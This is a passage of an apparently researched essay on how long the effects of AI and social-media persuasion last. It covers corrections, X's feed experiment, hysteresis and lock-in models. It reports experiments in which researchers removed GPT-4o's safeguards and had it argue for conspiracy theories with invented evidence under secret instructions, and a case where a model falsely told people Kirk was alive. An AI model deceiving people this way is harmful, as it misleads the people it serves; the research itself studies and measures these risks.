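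The strength of an attitude also affects how long a change in it lasts. An attitude is strong when a person is certain of it and considers it important. Weak attitudes are easier to shift than strong ones, and easier to shift back. Among people who said their conspiracy theory was extremely important to their view of the world, Costello, Pennycook and Rand found an effect of 5.8 points, less than half the average in either experiment. Views on basic income, by contrast, are very weak. Persuasion on such a subject will probably have a larger effect at first, but the effect may not last long.

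Beliefs about facts may outlast the attitudes they support. Participants in the social media trial answered five separate questions, and the effects on their answers faded at different rates. People whose chatbot had praised social media became less likely to say that scientists agree it harms mental health. That effect was 0.19 SD at first and still about 0.10 SD eight weeks later. The effect on whether they thought social media does more good than harm overall was smaller, at 0.07 SD, and had vanished by then. The margins of error are about ±0.08 SD, so the contrast is only suggestive. If it is real, a person's opinion of a policy could return to normal while they still believed something false about it.

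This could help explain why the change in conspiracy beliefs lasted, since those conversations were about facts. The AI also challenged the evidence each person had given for the theory. Once that evidence no longer seemed convincing, people could go on doubting the theory without remembering the AI's arguments. Their surroundings may also have helped. Someone who stops believing that the moon landing was faked will find the same view among most people and in most newspapers, whereas someone who changes their mind about immigration may return to friends who all hold the old view.

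Nobody has separated these explanations. One direct test would be to persuade people of a false theory and see whether they still believed it two months later, but leaving them misinformed for that long would be unethical. Researchers who have deliberately misled participants this way corrected them before the participants left.

### An immediate correction

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, recruited Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory, rating it between 25 and 75 on a scale from 0 to 100. An AI then argued for or against the theory and was allowed to invent evidence. In the first experiment, 1,092 people talked with a version of GPT-4o from which the researchers had removed nearly all the safeguards. In the second, 814 talked with the standard version.

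Everyone who had heard the case for a conspiracy theory then received a correction in two stages. First, they read a notice that the AI might have used false or fabricated information, and confirmed that they understood. Then they talked with a fresh copy of GPT-4o, which had the transcript of the first conversation, including the persuader's secret instructions, and was tasked with rebutting each false claim.

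| Change in belief, in points | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| After an AI argued against the theory | −12.1 | −12.9 |
| After an AI argued for the theory | +13.6 | +11.9 |
| From that point to the end of the correction | −19.2 | −15.4 |
| From the start to the end of the correction | −5.8 | −3.2 |

The rows do not add up exactly because the researchers adjusted some of the figures for people's initial beliefs. In both experiments, people believed the theory less after the correction than when they arrived. One participant began with 49% confidence that the government spreads "chemtrails" from aircraft to control behaviour. That rose to 99% after the AI argued for the theory, then fell to 10% after the correction.

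Corrections also reversed the effect in a later experiment with four newer models. In that experiment, people who had heard the case against a theory also had the corrective conversation, and it did not undo what they had learned. This makes it less likely that corrections work merely by making people distrust everything an AI has told them.

But the false conversation may still have influenced people after the correction. The correction was also a conversation with a persuasive AI, and people who heard only the case against a theory ended about 12 or 13 points below their starting point. Those who heard the false case first ended only 5.8 and 3.2 points below. The gap of roughly 6 to 10 points could be a remaining effect of the false persuasion, or it could be because the correcting AI had the narrower task of rebutting particular claims rather than arguing against the whole theory.

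How long the correction's effect lasts is also unknown, because Costello, Pelrine and colleagues measured belief only immediately afterwards. If the effect of the correction faded faster than the effect of the false claims, belief could rise again.

### Why a later correction may do less

The correction was close to ideal because it reached every participant within minutes and came from the people who had deceived them. Older research on misinformation gives reasons to expect corrections to work less well in ordinary life.

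The continued influence effect is the tendency of false information to keep shaping people's reasoning after a correction, even one they remember. In a 1994 experiment, Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert gave people a series of reports about a warehouse fire. Participants first read that a closet contained cans of paint and gas cylinders, and later that it had been empty. When asked what might have caused the thick smoke or the explosions, many still mentioned the paint and gas.

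One explanation is that the correction ruled out paint as the cause of the smoke without offering another cause. People seem to prefer an explanation they know is doubtful to none at all. Johnson and Seifert found that the effect was smaller when the correction supplied another cause, such as evidence of arson. A conversational AI can supply alternative explanations well. The one that corrected the chemtrails claim, for instance, explained that the trails people see are contrails.

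Belief perseverance is a closely related effect in which people keep a belief after the evidence that produced it has been completely discredited. Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard demonstrated it in 1975 by asking students to tell real suicide notes from fake ones and giving them made-up scores. Even after the researchers explained that they had decided the scores in advance, students who had received high scores rated their ability at the task higher than students who had received low scores did. The effect largely disappeared when the researchers also warned students about belief perseverance.

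In 1980 Craig Anderson, Lepper and Ross found that beliefs based on discredited evidence were especially persistent when people had written an explanation of why they might be true. People who have thought of their own reasons still have them after the original evidence is discredited. This could matter for people who have used a slanted writing assistant, because a later notice of the slant would not rebut the arguments they had added themselves.

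Misinformation usually has only a modest effect after it has been corrected. In 2020 Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky combined 32 studies of this continued influence and found that corrections removed most of the effect of misinformation, leaving an average of about 0.1 standard deviations. Corrections worked less well when they came after a delay, when people had heard the false claim several times, or when it had come from a credible source. They worked better when the source of the misinformation issued the correction itself.

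A slanted chatbot could combine all the unfavourable conditions. Its users may trust it and hear its claims repeatedly for months before anyone discovers the slant. The company could correct the claims through the same chatbot, as the researchers did, but it would have little reason to if it had slanted the chatbot on purpose. A newspaper or regulator would then have to correct them from outside.

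A correction from outside would miss many people. In the first conspiracy experiment, false persuasion raised belief by 13.6 points and the correction lowered it by 19.2. If the correction had reached only a fifth of the people persuaded, their average belief would have ended about 9.8 points above its starting level (13.6 − 0.2 × 19.2). To return the average to that level, the correction would have had to reach 71% of them (13.6/19.2), or 77% using the second experiment's figures.

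A correction that lists errors may also miss much of the argument, because only about a quarter of the claims the AI made in favour of the conspiracy theories were clearly false. The most accurate quarter of conversations still raised belief by 10.7 points in the first experiment and 11.5 in the second, because true facts can mislead when presented selectively or out of context.

The people who most need a correction may not trust it. Participants in the first experiment rated the AI that argued for a conspiracy theory as more informative and more collaborative than the one that argued against it. Their general trust in AI also rose more after talking to the AI that argued for the theory, by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale compared with 0.37. An outside critic would be competing with a source these participants had come to like. Costello, Pennycook and Rand also found smaller effects among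 people with little trust in institutions or in AI, although even those groups changed their beliefs somewhat.

Correcting a false belief may not restore the attitude it changed. In experiments published in 2016, Emily Thorson found that false accusations continued to damage people's opinions of a politician even after those people accepted that the accusations were untrue. She called these lingering effects "belief echoes". The experiments that corrected AI persuasion measured belief in a conspiracy theory, so they don't show whether a voter would go back to liking a candidate.

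### Correcting rumours within days

An early correction leaves people less time to repeat a rumour or build other beliefs on it, but it must be made while little is known about what happened. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tested whether AI could help at this stage. They studied conspiracy theories about the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025.

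The experiments took place three to eleven days after these events and involved 472 and 1,042 people who held conspiratorial views about them. Some discussed their view with a Gemini model that tried to change it, and others read a list of 15 facts from mainstream news organisations. A comparison group debated an AI about whether cats or dogs make better companions.

Compared with that group, the conversations reduced belief by 7.0 points in the Trump experiment and 7.5 in the Kirk experiment. The list of facts reduced it by only about 1 point in each. The conversations were therefore several times as effective as the kind of fact sheet a newspaper might publish, but only about half as effective as conversations about older theories.

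Because little was known about the gunman's motives after the assassination attempt on Trump, the AI relied less on evidence than it does with older theories. It more often stressed that an unanswered question is not proof of a plot, and encouraged people to wait for reliable sources. This reduced belief in a conspiracy but did not increase trust in the official explanation, perhaps because officials had explained so little. In the Kirk experiment, where investigators had released more information, trust in the official explanation rose by about 5 points.

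AI can also get recent events wrong when it tries to correct people. In 34 of the conversations about Kirk, the model wrongly told the participant that Kirk had not been murdered. Leaving out these conversations did not materially change the immediate results, but a system used by millions of people would repeat such an error many times.

The later surveys did not show whether the corrections lasted, because they asked about different events. Two months after the first assassination attempt on Trump, a gunman was found on one of his properties. In a sample of just 270 people, those who had earlier discussed the first attempt with the AI had about half the odds of believing that only a powerful few would ever know the truth about the second incident.

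In the larger follow-up to the Kirk experiment, with 872 people, the earlier conversation had no detectable effect on conspiracy beliefs about an attack on a Michigan church. It lowered belief in other popular conspiracy theories by 3.3 points. When the researchers adjusted for differences between those who returned and those who did not, the reduction shrank to 2.3 points and was no longer statistically significant.

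One conversation may therefore correct a belief without making people much better at resisting the next false claim. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) provides similar evidence. Over four weeks, participants judged whether items were true or false before, during and after receiving help from an AI. The AI consistently corrected their mistakes during the conversations, but their unaided accuracy on new items afterwards declined over the weeks. Fatigue may explain part of the decline. People may also have begun to rely on the AI, in which case they would need it again for each new rumour and would find it hard to notice if the AI itself had misled them.

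## Why opinion may not return when the source of influence is removed

Switching off a chatbot or deleting a network of fake accounts stops new messages, but earlier messages may already have changed whom people listen to, what they have said in public or which group they feel they belong to. Any of these changes can keep an opinion in place. The best experimental evidence for this concerns the algorithm that selects posts on the social network X, not a chatbot.

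### Switching X's algorithm on and off

X gives its users two feeds. "Following" shows posts from the accounts they follow, newest first. In "For you", an algorithm reorders those posts, hides some and adds others from accounts the user does not follow. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned active American users to one of the two feeds in the summer of 2023 and paid them to keep to it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who completed the final survey, about 85% said they had mostly or always used the assigned feed. The researchers worked independently of X.

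The study included two experiments. In the first, some of the 1,206 people who had been using the chronological feed switched the algorithm on, and the rest stayed as they were. In the second, some of the 3,759 people who had been using the algorithm switched it off. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between those who switched and those who did not.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
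|---|---|---|
| Prioritising issues that Republicans stress, such as immigration and crime | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considering the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Not having a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Following any conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the effects of switching on are statistically significant, though their margins of error are wide. The effect on views of the Trump investigations, for instance, could be anywhere from 0.8 to 10.2 points. None of the effects of switching off are significant, and a small sample can't be the reason, because that group was three times as large. On an index of all the policy and current-events questions, switching on moved people 0.12 standard deviations (SD) to the right. Switching off moved people 0.02 SD to the right, with a margin of error of about 0.04. A full reversal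 would have moved them 0.12 SD to the left, far outside that range.

Gauthier and colleagues traced the difference to the accounts people follow. They recorded the first 100 posts in both feeds for several hundred participants. News organisations supplied 27% of posts in the chronological feed and 11% in the algorithmic one, while political activists supplied 22% and 27%. People who switched the algorithm on began to follow some of the conservative activists it showed them. Those accounts stay on a user's list until the user removes them, even if the user switches the algorithm off.

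After people had spent seven weeks with the algorithm, their chronological feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched to it. Anyone who went back to "Following" would therefore have returned to a different feed from the one they left. Long-standing users of the algorithm had probably followed such accounts for years, which would explain why switching it off did not change their views.

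### How far the X result extends

In the experiment, some users switched the algorithm on and others switched it off, but nobody switched it on and then off again. The opinions that the second group held before they first used the algorithm are unknown. A press release, Nature Asia's *X’s algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026), therefore overstates the evidence when it reports that the effects persist after users return to a chronological feed. A direct test would switch the algorithm off again for half of the people who had switched it on, then question everyone again some months later.

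The 24% of participants who began on the chronological feed had chosen it over the default, and they were somewhat older, better educated and more likely to use X for news. The asymmetry remained when the researchers weighted the two groups to match on such characteristics. But people who want control over their feed may also react differently to new content, and weighting cannot correct for unmeasured traits.

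Party loyalty and feelings towards the two parties did not change in either direction. The University of St. Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026) suggests that such identities may take much longer than a few weeks to shift. However, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) found that moving hostile partisan posts up or down the feed changed how people felt about the other party in a ten-day experiment with 1,256 users of X.

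A ranking algorithm introduces people to others they can follow, whereas a conversation with a chatbot doesn't leave them subscribed to anything. This may be one reason why most of the effect of a single political conversation fades within months. The X result is more relevant to a chatbot that recommends newsletters, groups or commentators, but researchers have yet to test whether such recommendations prolong the chatbot's influence.

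### Why removing content from Facebook changed so little

Before the X experiment, the main evidence on feed algorithms suggested they had no political effect. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election. People spent much less time on the platforms. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that, on Facebook, the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two thirds and the share of uncivil content fell by almost half. Yet polarisation, political knowledge and other key attitudes did not change significantly.

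The Facebook experiment only switched the algorithm off. If opinions stay the same when a source is removed, the source may never have influenced them, or its influence may last. The removal may also have been too brief or too small to matter. On X, switching the algorithm off also gave a null result, and an effect appeared only among people who switched it on. Facebook's algorithm could still have been politically harmless, because it belonged to a different company and ranked different content.

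The same ambiguity affects a newer experiment on Facebook and Instagram, led by Olivier Bergeron-Boutin and described in UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026). For three months around the 2020 election, the researchers removed posts by repeat sources of falsehoods from the feeds of half of nearly 16,000 volunteers. Exposure to those sources fell by about 70%, but none of the ten outcomes changed on either platform, including belief in false claims. The removed posts were only about three of the 250 a Facebook user saw each day. Meta, which owns both platforms, was also running 63 emergency measures against falsehoods for all users at the time. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) raises the same problem with the earlier experiment, whose comparison group was not using Facebook's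 normal algorithm.

If the influence comes from the accounts people follow, removing those accounts should do more than changing the feed, and some evidence suggests that it does. *Unfollowing hyperpartisan social media influencers durably reduces out-party animosity* reports that people paid to unfollow such influencers on X felt 23.5% more favourable towards the other party than a comparison group, and that the effect lasted at least six months. Gauthier and colleagues point out that leaving Facebook, which cuts people off from everyone they follow there, reduced polarisation in a 2018 experiment.

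Someone who changes their own feed still hears from people who haven't. Iyer notes that Facebook users with a chronological feed often saw posts from friends whose feeds were still algorithmic. Removing the algorithm for everyone might therefore have a larger effect than removing it for a few volunteers. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) estimates that a chronological feed would consistently make online debate less segregated, an effect visible only when the whole system is studied. This finding concerns who interacts with whom, though, and people's opinions might not change as a result.

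### Ties, commitments and distrust

Followers can come to feel something like friendship for the person whose account they follow. In *How social media creators shape mass politics*, Chmel, Kim and colleagues (2025) recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 and paid some of them to follow five progressive video creators before the 2024 election. Participants could earn $20 for each of nine quizzes they passed on the creators' non-political videos. Around the election, those paid to follow the progressive creators held policy views about 0.1 standard deviations to the left of people paid to follow creators who avoided politics.

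People kept watching the political creators after the payments stopped. By January the shift in attitudes had weakened, but they still favoured liberal over conservative causes by about 10 percentage points more when choosing where to donate. The persuasion worked best on those who trusted the creators and felt connected to them. The payments were the original cause, but the relationship with the creators continued without them. Many people also feel close to a chatbot, but a company can switch it off, whereas a human creator will carry on posting.

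A public commitment can have a similar effect. In a 1955 experiment, Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard asked students to judge the lengths of lines while the rest of the group gave wrong answers. Students who had first written down and signed their own judgements were much less likely to go along with the group. If an AI persuades someone to sign a petition or argue with relatives, that person may defend the position long after forgetting the AI's reasons. The experiment involved trivial judgements and lasted minutes, so it only suggests that this could happen with political views.

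Persuasion can also be harder to reverse if it undermines trust in whoever might correct it. Suppose someone is 80% sure of a false claim (odds of 4 to 1), and a newspaper then reports that it is false. If they think the newspaper is right 90% of the time, the odds fall to 4 × 0.1/0.9, or about 0.44 to 1, and their confidence drops to 31%. If an AI has convinced them that the newspaper is right only half the time, the report gives them no evidence either way, and they remain 80% sure. If they think it is right only 30% of the time, the odds rise to 4 × 0.7/0.3, and the correction makes them 90% sure. Removing the AI does not remove this distrust, which would need to be corrected first.

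### Hysteresis

Hysteresis is a system's failure to return to its earlier state after the cause of the change is removed. Suppose a person adopts a view when 60% of their contacts hold it and drops it only when the share falls below 40%. The table shows this person's view as the share rises and then falls.

| Share of contacts who hold the view | 30% | 50% | 60% | 50% | 40% | 39% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
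| Does the person hold it? | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Whether the person holds the view at 50% depends on what happened before. They hold it if the percentage has fallen to that level, but not if it has risen to it.

The effect is stronger when everyone follows this rule, because each person who adopts the view helps keep others from giving it up. Imagine a large community in which everyone has 100 contacts who are representative of the whole. Half the community holds the view, and this is stable because 50% is too low for anyone to adopt it and too high for anyone to give it up. A campaign then gives each person 25 more contacts, all of them artificial accounts that support the view. Now 75 of each person's 125 contacts support it, which is exactly 60%, so everyone adopts it.

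When the platform deletes the artificial accounts, each person's 100 remaining contacts all hold the view, so nobody drops it. An opposing campaign would need more than 150 artificial accounts per person to reverse the effect of 25, because 100 supporters among 250 contacts is still 40%, which is enough for a person to keep the view.

Ordinary fading would not restore the old balance either. If a tenth of the community forgot why they had changed their minds and dropped the new view, 90% of their contacts would still hold it, and they would adopt it again. In the experiments that measured fading, the people persuaded were scattered individuals, whose friends presumably kept their old opinions and could persuade them back. A change across a whole community might fade much more slowly than the changes in those experiments did.

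The thresholds here are invented, and the rule depends only on contacts. Real people also read the news, learn from experience and sometimes enjoy disagreeing, and any of these can bring back an old view. A view could also become fixed in one social circle and never spread to the next.

More detailed models can also produce hysteresis. Törnberg, Andersson and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the emergence of affective polarization in the social media society*, simulated people whose loyalty to a group depends on whom they meet. The simulation had two stable states, one with weak identities and mixed groups and the other with strong identities and uniform groups. Making it easier to find similar people could move the society into the second state, but making it harder again did not readily reverse the change.

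### A simulation of polarisation that does not reverse

Macy, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Polarization and tipping points*, used a simulation to ask whether a divided group comes back together when the causes of division weaken. It contains 100 agents, or simulated people, in two parties of 50. Each agent has a position on ten issues, and at the start these positions have nothing to do with party. At each step, one agent chosen at random meets another and moves either towards or away from the other's positions. The choice depends on the distance between them:

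distance = β × party difference + (1 − β) × issue difference

probability of moving closer = 1/(1 + e^(10 × (distance − (1 − α))))

β is the importance of party and α is intolerance of disagreement, both from 0 to 1. The party difference is 0 for members of the same party and 1 for members of different parties. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and two agents have an issue difference of 0.2. If they belong to the same party, their distance is 0.1 and the chance of moving closer is 98%. If they belong to different parties, their distance is 0.6 and the chance is only 27%. The same disagreement on the issues therefore tends to shrink inside a party and grow between parties.

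Macy and colleagues gradually raised the importance of party until the two sides suddenly split on the issues, then lowered it. With intolerance at 0.1, the split persisted until party was far less important than when the split began. At 0.3, it persisted even when party no longer mattered, because by then the two sides disagreed so much on the issues that they repelled each other regardless of party.

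The simulations also introduced a shared threat, such as a pandemic, on which all the agents initially agreed. If the threat mattered enough to them, this agreement spread to the old issues, but if it mattered too little, they came to divide over the threat along the old lines. At intermediate levels of importance, runs with identical settings could end either way.

The simulation depends heavily on the assumption that people move away from those they disagree with. Conversations with AI have mostly had the opposite effect, moving opponents of a policy towards the AI's position on average. People may react differently to a member of a rival party, but the assumption needs evidence. The simulated agents also never change party, are all equally tolerant, can meet anyone in the group, and answer to no leaders, voters or lobbyists.

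Macy and colleagues designed the model for small, closely connected bodies such as a legislature. They do not claim that it predicts real events, and they warn that its tipping points may not exist among ordinary voters. For AI persuasion, the model supports only the conclusion that if a campaign made a parliament more partisan for a while, ending the campaign might not be enough to restore cooperation.

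### Acts that outlast the opinion

Even if people return completely to their earlier opinion, a decision they made in the meantime may stand. The Brexit referendum shows how a decision can outlast its majority, although AI had nothing to do with the vote, and opinion later changed partly through disappointment and the arrival of new voters rather than through fading. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *10 Years After the Brexit Referendum* (2026) records that 51.89% of British voters chose to leave the European Union in June 2016. Ten years later, Britain was still outside the EU, though YouGov's *What do Britons think of Brexit 10 years since the referendum* (2026) found that only 30% of Britons thought the decision right and 57% thought it wrong.

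Brexit also shows why reversing a decision may not restore what came before. YouGov found that 55% of Britons supported rejoining the EU, but only 35% did if Britain had to give up its former exemptions from EU policies such as the single currency. Britain might negotiate some exemptions, but it could not assume it would regain the old ones. Kellner (2026) argues in *Ten years after the Brexit referendum* that rejoining would be long and difficult, and that public support might not hold during the process.

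Less famous decisions can last even longer. Among close referendums in American states since 1900, just under 80% of the measures that narrowly passed were in force a century later, compared with just under 40% of those that narrowly failed. Public support for the two groups was almost equal on polling day, so most of the gap comes from the result itself. The main reason is probably that once a vote is over, few people think about the subject and nobody organises a repeal. A persuasive effect that lasted a few weeks could therefore settle a policy for decades if a close vote fell within those weeks.

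The effects of an election also persist, though less strongly. Elected politicians can pass laws before the next election, and in American legislatures the result of one election influences who wins the seat for at least a decade.

Violence is the extreme case, because no later vote can undo it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI persuades a million people that a minority group is plotting against them, and each believer has a one-in-a-million chance per day of attacking someone. If the belief lasts 30 days on average, about 30 attacks will follow. A correction that cut the average to 10 days would prevent about 20 of them, but about 10 would still happen before people stopped believing in the plot.

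## Two models of how a society's opinions become hard to change

Ideologies have always competed for followers, and those that urge believers to convert others tend to grow. But they spread imperfectly, because people misunderstand them, lose interest or meet other ideas. *Risks from AI persuasion* (Barnes, 2021) argued that highly persuasive AI could remove many of these limits. An ideology could then pass from person to person almost unchanged, and its success would depend less on whether it was true. Its followers would also have reason to keep their children away from other AI systems for fear of manipulation. In an extreme case, society might split into isolated groups that cannot cooperate, or settle into a stable dictatorship. Others argued at about the same time that access to persuasive tools would be unequal, so a few well-equipped ideologies might crowd out the rest.

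This argument can hold even though persuasive effects fade. Barnes points out that an AI doesn't have to change someone's mind permanently in one conversation if it becomes the source they trust most and gets them to come back before the effect wears off.

Barnes was far from certain that any of this would happen. One scenario was an AI that about half of people would trust above all other sources after talking with it. Barnes gave a 15% chance that developers could build such an AI at least a year before AI became capable of long-term strategic planning. Barnes also guessed that the whole threat was about a tenth as large as the danger from AI systems with harmful goals of their own.

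Experiments have since shown that AI is very persuasive, but not that it entrenches ideologies. Two mathematical models suggest how opinions might become entrenched. In one, a chatbot and its users accidentally mislead each other, and in the other, a political elite deliberately shapes opinion.

### The lock-in hypothesis

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) use "lock-in" to mean that a belief stays dominant while the alternatives shrink or vanish. They propose that ordinary chatbots could cause lock-in by learning from people who have already learned from chatbots.

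Suppose a woman guesses that a new bridge will cost £50 million and says so to a chatbot, whose developer later trains it on conversations like hers. When she then asks it about the bridge, it answers £50 million. She takes this as independent confirmation, although the answer comes partly from her own guess, so she counts the same evidence twice. She repeats the figure with more confidence, the chatbot is trained on that too, and other users hear it. Everyone becomes surer of the cost without learning anything new about the bridge.

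In Qiu and colleagues' equations, everyone is trying to estimate the same unknown quantity. Each user gets a new, slightly inaccurate measurement of it in every round. Users do not talk to one another. They combine their own measurements with the AI's latest estimate, and the AI combines the estimates of all its users. More confident estimates count for more. The group locks in a false belief if:

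(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1

N is the number of participants including the AI, so there are N − 1 users. λ₁ is the weight the AI gives to each user's stated confidence, and λ₂ is the weight each user gives to the AI's. A weight of 0 means ignoring the other party, 0.1 means discounting their confidence by a factor of ten, and 1 means treating it as equally well founded as one's own.

The left side of the condition measures how much of an increase in users' confidence returns to them through the AI. If every user becomes more confident by 1 unit, the AI's confidence rises by λ₁ for each of the N − 1 users. Each user then adds the AI's total increase multiplied by λ₂, which is (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ units. If this product is less than 1, the increases shrink with each round and new evidence eventually outweighs them. If it is more than 1, the increases grow with each round, while new evidence keeps arriving at a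 steady rate and matters less and less.

With N = 101, there are 100 users and one AI. The table shows what happens when the AI and its users give each other the same weight.

| λ₁ and λ₂ | 1 unit of confidence after one trip | After ten trips | Final belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.12 | True |
| 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | True, but users are overconfident on the way |
| 0.11 | 1.21 | 6.7 | False |

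Lock-in therefore requires users to give the AI's opinion only slightly more than a tenth of the weight they give their own. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group gets larger, so the trust required would not necessarily fall to almost zero with a billion users. The threshold depends on the total weight the AI gives its users, which is (N − 1)λ₁. In the 100-user case with weights of 0.1, this total is 10, as if the crowd were worth ten people. If the AI treated a crowd of any size as worth only one person, lock-in would require λ₂ to be above 1, meaning that users would have to trust the AI more than themselves.

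A separate AI for each person would also raise the threshold. N would be 2, so λ₁λ₂ would have to exceed 1, and at least one of the pair would have to trust the other more than itself. In *A Sketch of AI-Driven Epistemic Lock-In*, a piece of speculative fiction, Gooen (2025) imagines an intermediate case in which each political camp has its own AI adviser, and the advisers become steadily better at keeping their users loyal. Opinions harden within each camp, much as Barnes feared, while the public as a whole stays divided.

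### How wrong and how permanent the belief would be

Qiu and colleagues prove that the final belief will not be exactly right, but they do not show that it will be badly wrong. Their equations imply that users settle on a weighted average of all the measurements, with the earliest counting most. With 100 users and weights of 0.11, each round's measurements count about 9% less than those from the round before. If only the users take measurements and their errors are independent, the errors mostly cancel, and the final belief would typically miss the truth by about 2% of the usual error in a single measurement.

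An error that everyone shares does not average out. Suppose a rumour makes every measurement 10 points too high for the first ten rounds, and later measurements are unaffected. If users relied only on their own measurements, their average would be 0.1 points too high after 1,000 rounds. With the feedback loop, it would settle about 6 points too high. A short campaign at the right moment could therefore have a lasting effect.

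However, that effect would last only as long as the loop. In the equations, each user keeps a separate record of their own measurements. If users stopped listening to the AI, λ₂ would fall to zero and they would immediately return to their own records, which by then would be almost right. This makes lock-in easier to reverse than hysteresis, in which opinion stays changed after its cause has gone. Real people would probably recover less easily, because they forget which of their beliefs came from experience and which from a chatbot.

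The basic result also assumes that trust never changes. Qiu and colleagues extend the result to trust that changes slowly, as long as the loop stays strong enough to amplify itself. A scandal could break that condition. If users' trust fell far enough, the old echo would start to fade and new evidence would gradually correct the belief.

They also acknowledge that people check facts and that AI can gain some abilities independently of people. For example, a developer can train an AI on mathematical problems with checkable answers. But users in the equations already receive a steady supply of independent evidence, and that is not enough to prevent lock-in. The developer would also have to lower λ₁, which makes the AI rely less on users' opinions. That is easier on the cost of a bridge than on the morality of abortion, where an AI has little to learn from except what people think. Moral questions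 may not even have a true answer for the group to miss, so the proof applies to them only loosely.

### Simulations with AI agents

Qiu and colleagues tested the loop in ordinary language by using GPT-4.1 nano, a small AI model, to simulate 100 people. The same model simulated an authority that these agents consulted. In every round, the authority read the agents' opinions and gave its own, and the agents then revised theirs. The four topics came from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView. One was whether population decline is good for future generations, and another whether the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg had failed her ideals by not retiring after a second cancer diagnosis.

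The agents started in two opposed camps on the Ginsburg question, with an average near the middle of a scale from 0 to 1. After 200 rounds, almost all of them were close to 0.9. Across eight runs, the group ended near 0.1 or 0.9 on every subject.

The instructions probably encouraged this result. They described the authority as an expert and the agents as keen to learn, and they required the agents to take an unambiguous position. The agents also received no new evidence, whereas users in the equations get some every round. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge this gap and want future simulations to include evidence that conflicts with the authority.

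AI agents may also converge without influencing one another. Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026), in *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, had groups of 25 agents discuss contested subjects for ten rounds, and also ran the same agents alone. The variance in the solitary agents' opinions fell by 44% on average, though each agent saw only its own earlier replies. Groups ended with even less varied opinions in 98 of 108 comparisons, so interaction also had an effect. But a simulation without solitary agents can't show how much of the convergence comes from interaction.

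Simulated people may be too easy to influence as well. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked 391 British people for their views before and after they read comments from r/ChangeMyView. Six AI models then tried to predict each person's final answer. The models changed position more often than the people did, though usually by less. Over 200 rounds, many small changes could add up and shift a simulated group's opinions much further than a real group's. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026) also found that people's beliefs were more rigid than those of the AI models imitating them.

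Adding real people to a group of AI agents might therefore slow the loss of diversity. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites a story-revision experiment in which AI-only groups lost diversity, while mixed groups of people and AI preserved it better.

### Evidence from real conversations

Qiu and colleagues also looked for signs of a feedback loop in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over about a year. They measured the diversity of concepts in users' messages, concentrating on those related to morality, politics or religion. If a loop were narrowing people's ideas, this diversity should fall over time, and should start to fall faster after each model update, because the new version has learned from more recent human data.

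| Test | Result for moral, political and religious concepts |
|---|---|
| Trend among GPT-4 conversations | Diversity fell |
| Trend among GPT-3.5 conversations | Diversity rose on the main measure |
| Change in trend after a GPT-4 update | Downward |
| Change in trend after the earlier GPT-3.5 update | Downward |
| Change in trend after the later GPT-3.5 update | Downward on the main measure, unclear on others |

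The researchers then followed the most active 1% of users across the updates. The estimated effect of updates was negative in all six versions of this analysis, but statistically significant in only two.

The changes in the trend when the chatbot was updated are the best evidence for a loop. Most other influences, such as the news or the kinds of people using the site, change gradually and should not alter the trend on a particular day. But an update changes many things about a chatbot at once. If the new version was better at some tasks and worse at others, people might have used it for different things without changing their views. Qiu and colleagues say they do not yet know why diversity dropped and describe the evidence as preliminary.

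The measure also tracks the subjects people bring up rather than their opinions. Two users who ask about abortion contribute similar concepts even if they hold opposite views. Diversity rose among GPT-3.5 conversations, which shows that people can also broaden their use of a chatbot, perhaps as they discover what it can do.

A randomised experiment would be more informative. Qiu and colleagues suggest a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers for some users but not others. To test the whole loop, researchers would also have to retrain the chatbot on what those users later said.

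### Why an elite might want a divided public

*Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models a political elite that deliberately pays to change public opinion, whereas nobody intends the outcome in the lock-in hypothesis. In each period the elite wants one of two opposing policies, and it can't be sure which it will want in the next. It can carry out a policy only if at least half the public supports it. The cost of persuasion rises faster than the number of people persuaded, so shifting 20% of the public costs more than twice as much as shifting 10%.

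Suppose the elite gains a benefit of 1 whenever it gets the policy it wants, and pays kx² to shift a share x of the public. Here k measures how expensive persuasion is, so better AI would lower it. The elite breaks even when kx² = 1, or x = 1/√k. At k = 25, it can profitably shift up to 20% of the public, enough to pass a policy that starts with 30% support. At k = 4, it can shift up to 50%, enough to pass a policy that starts with no support.

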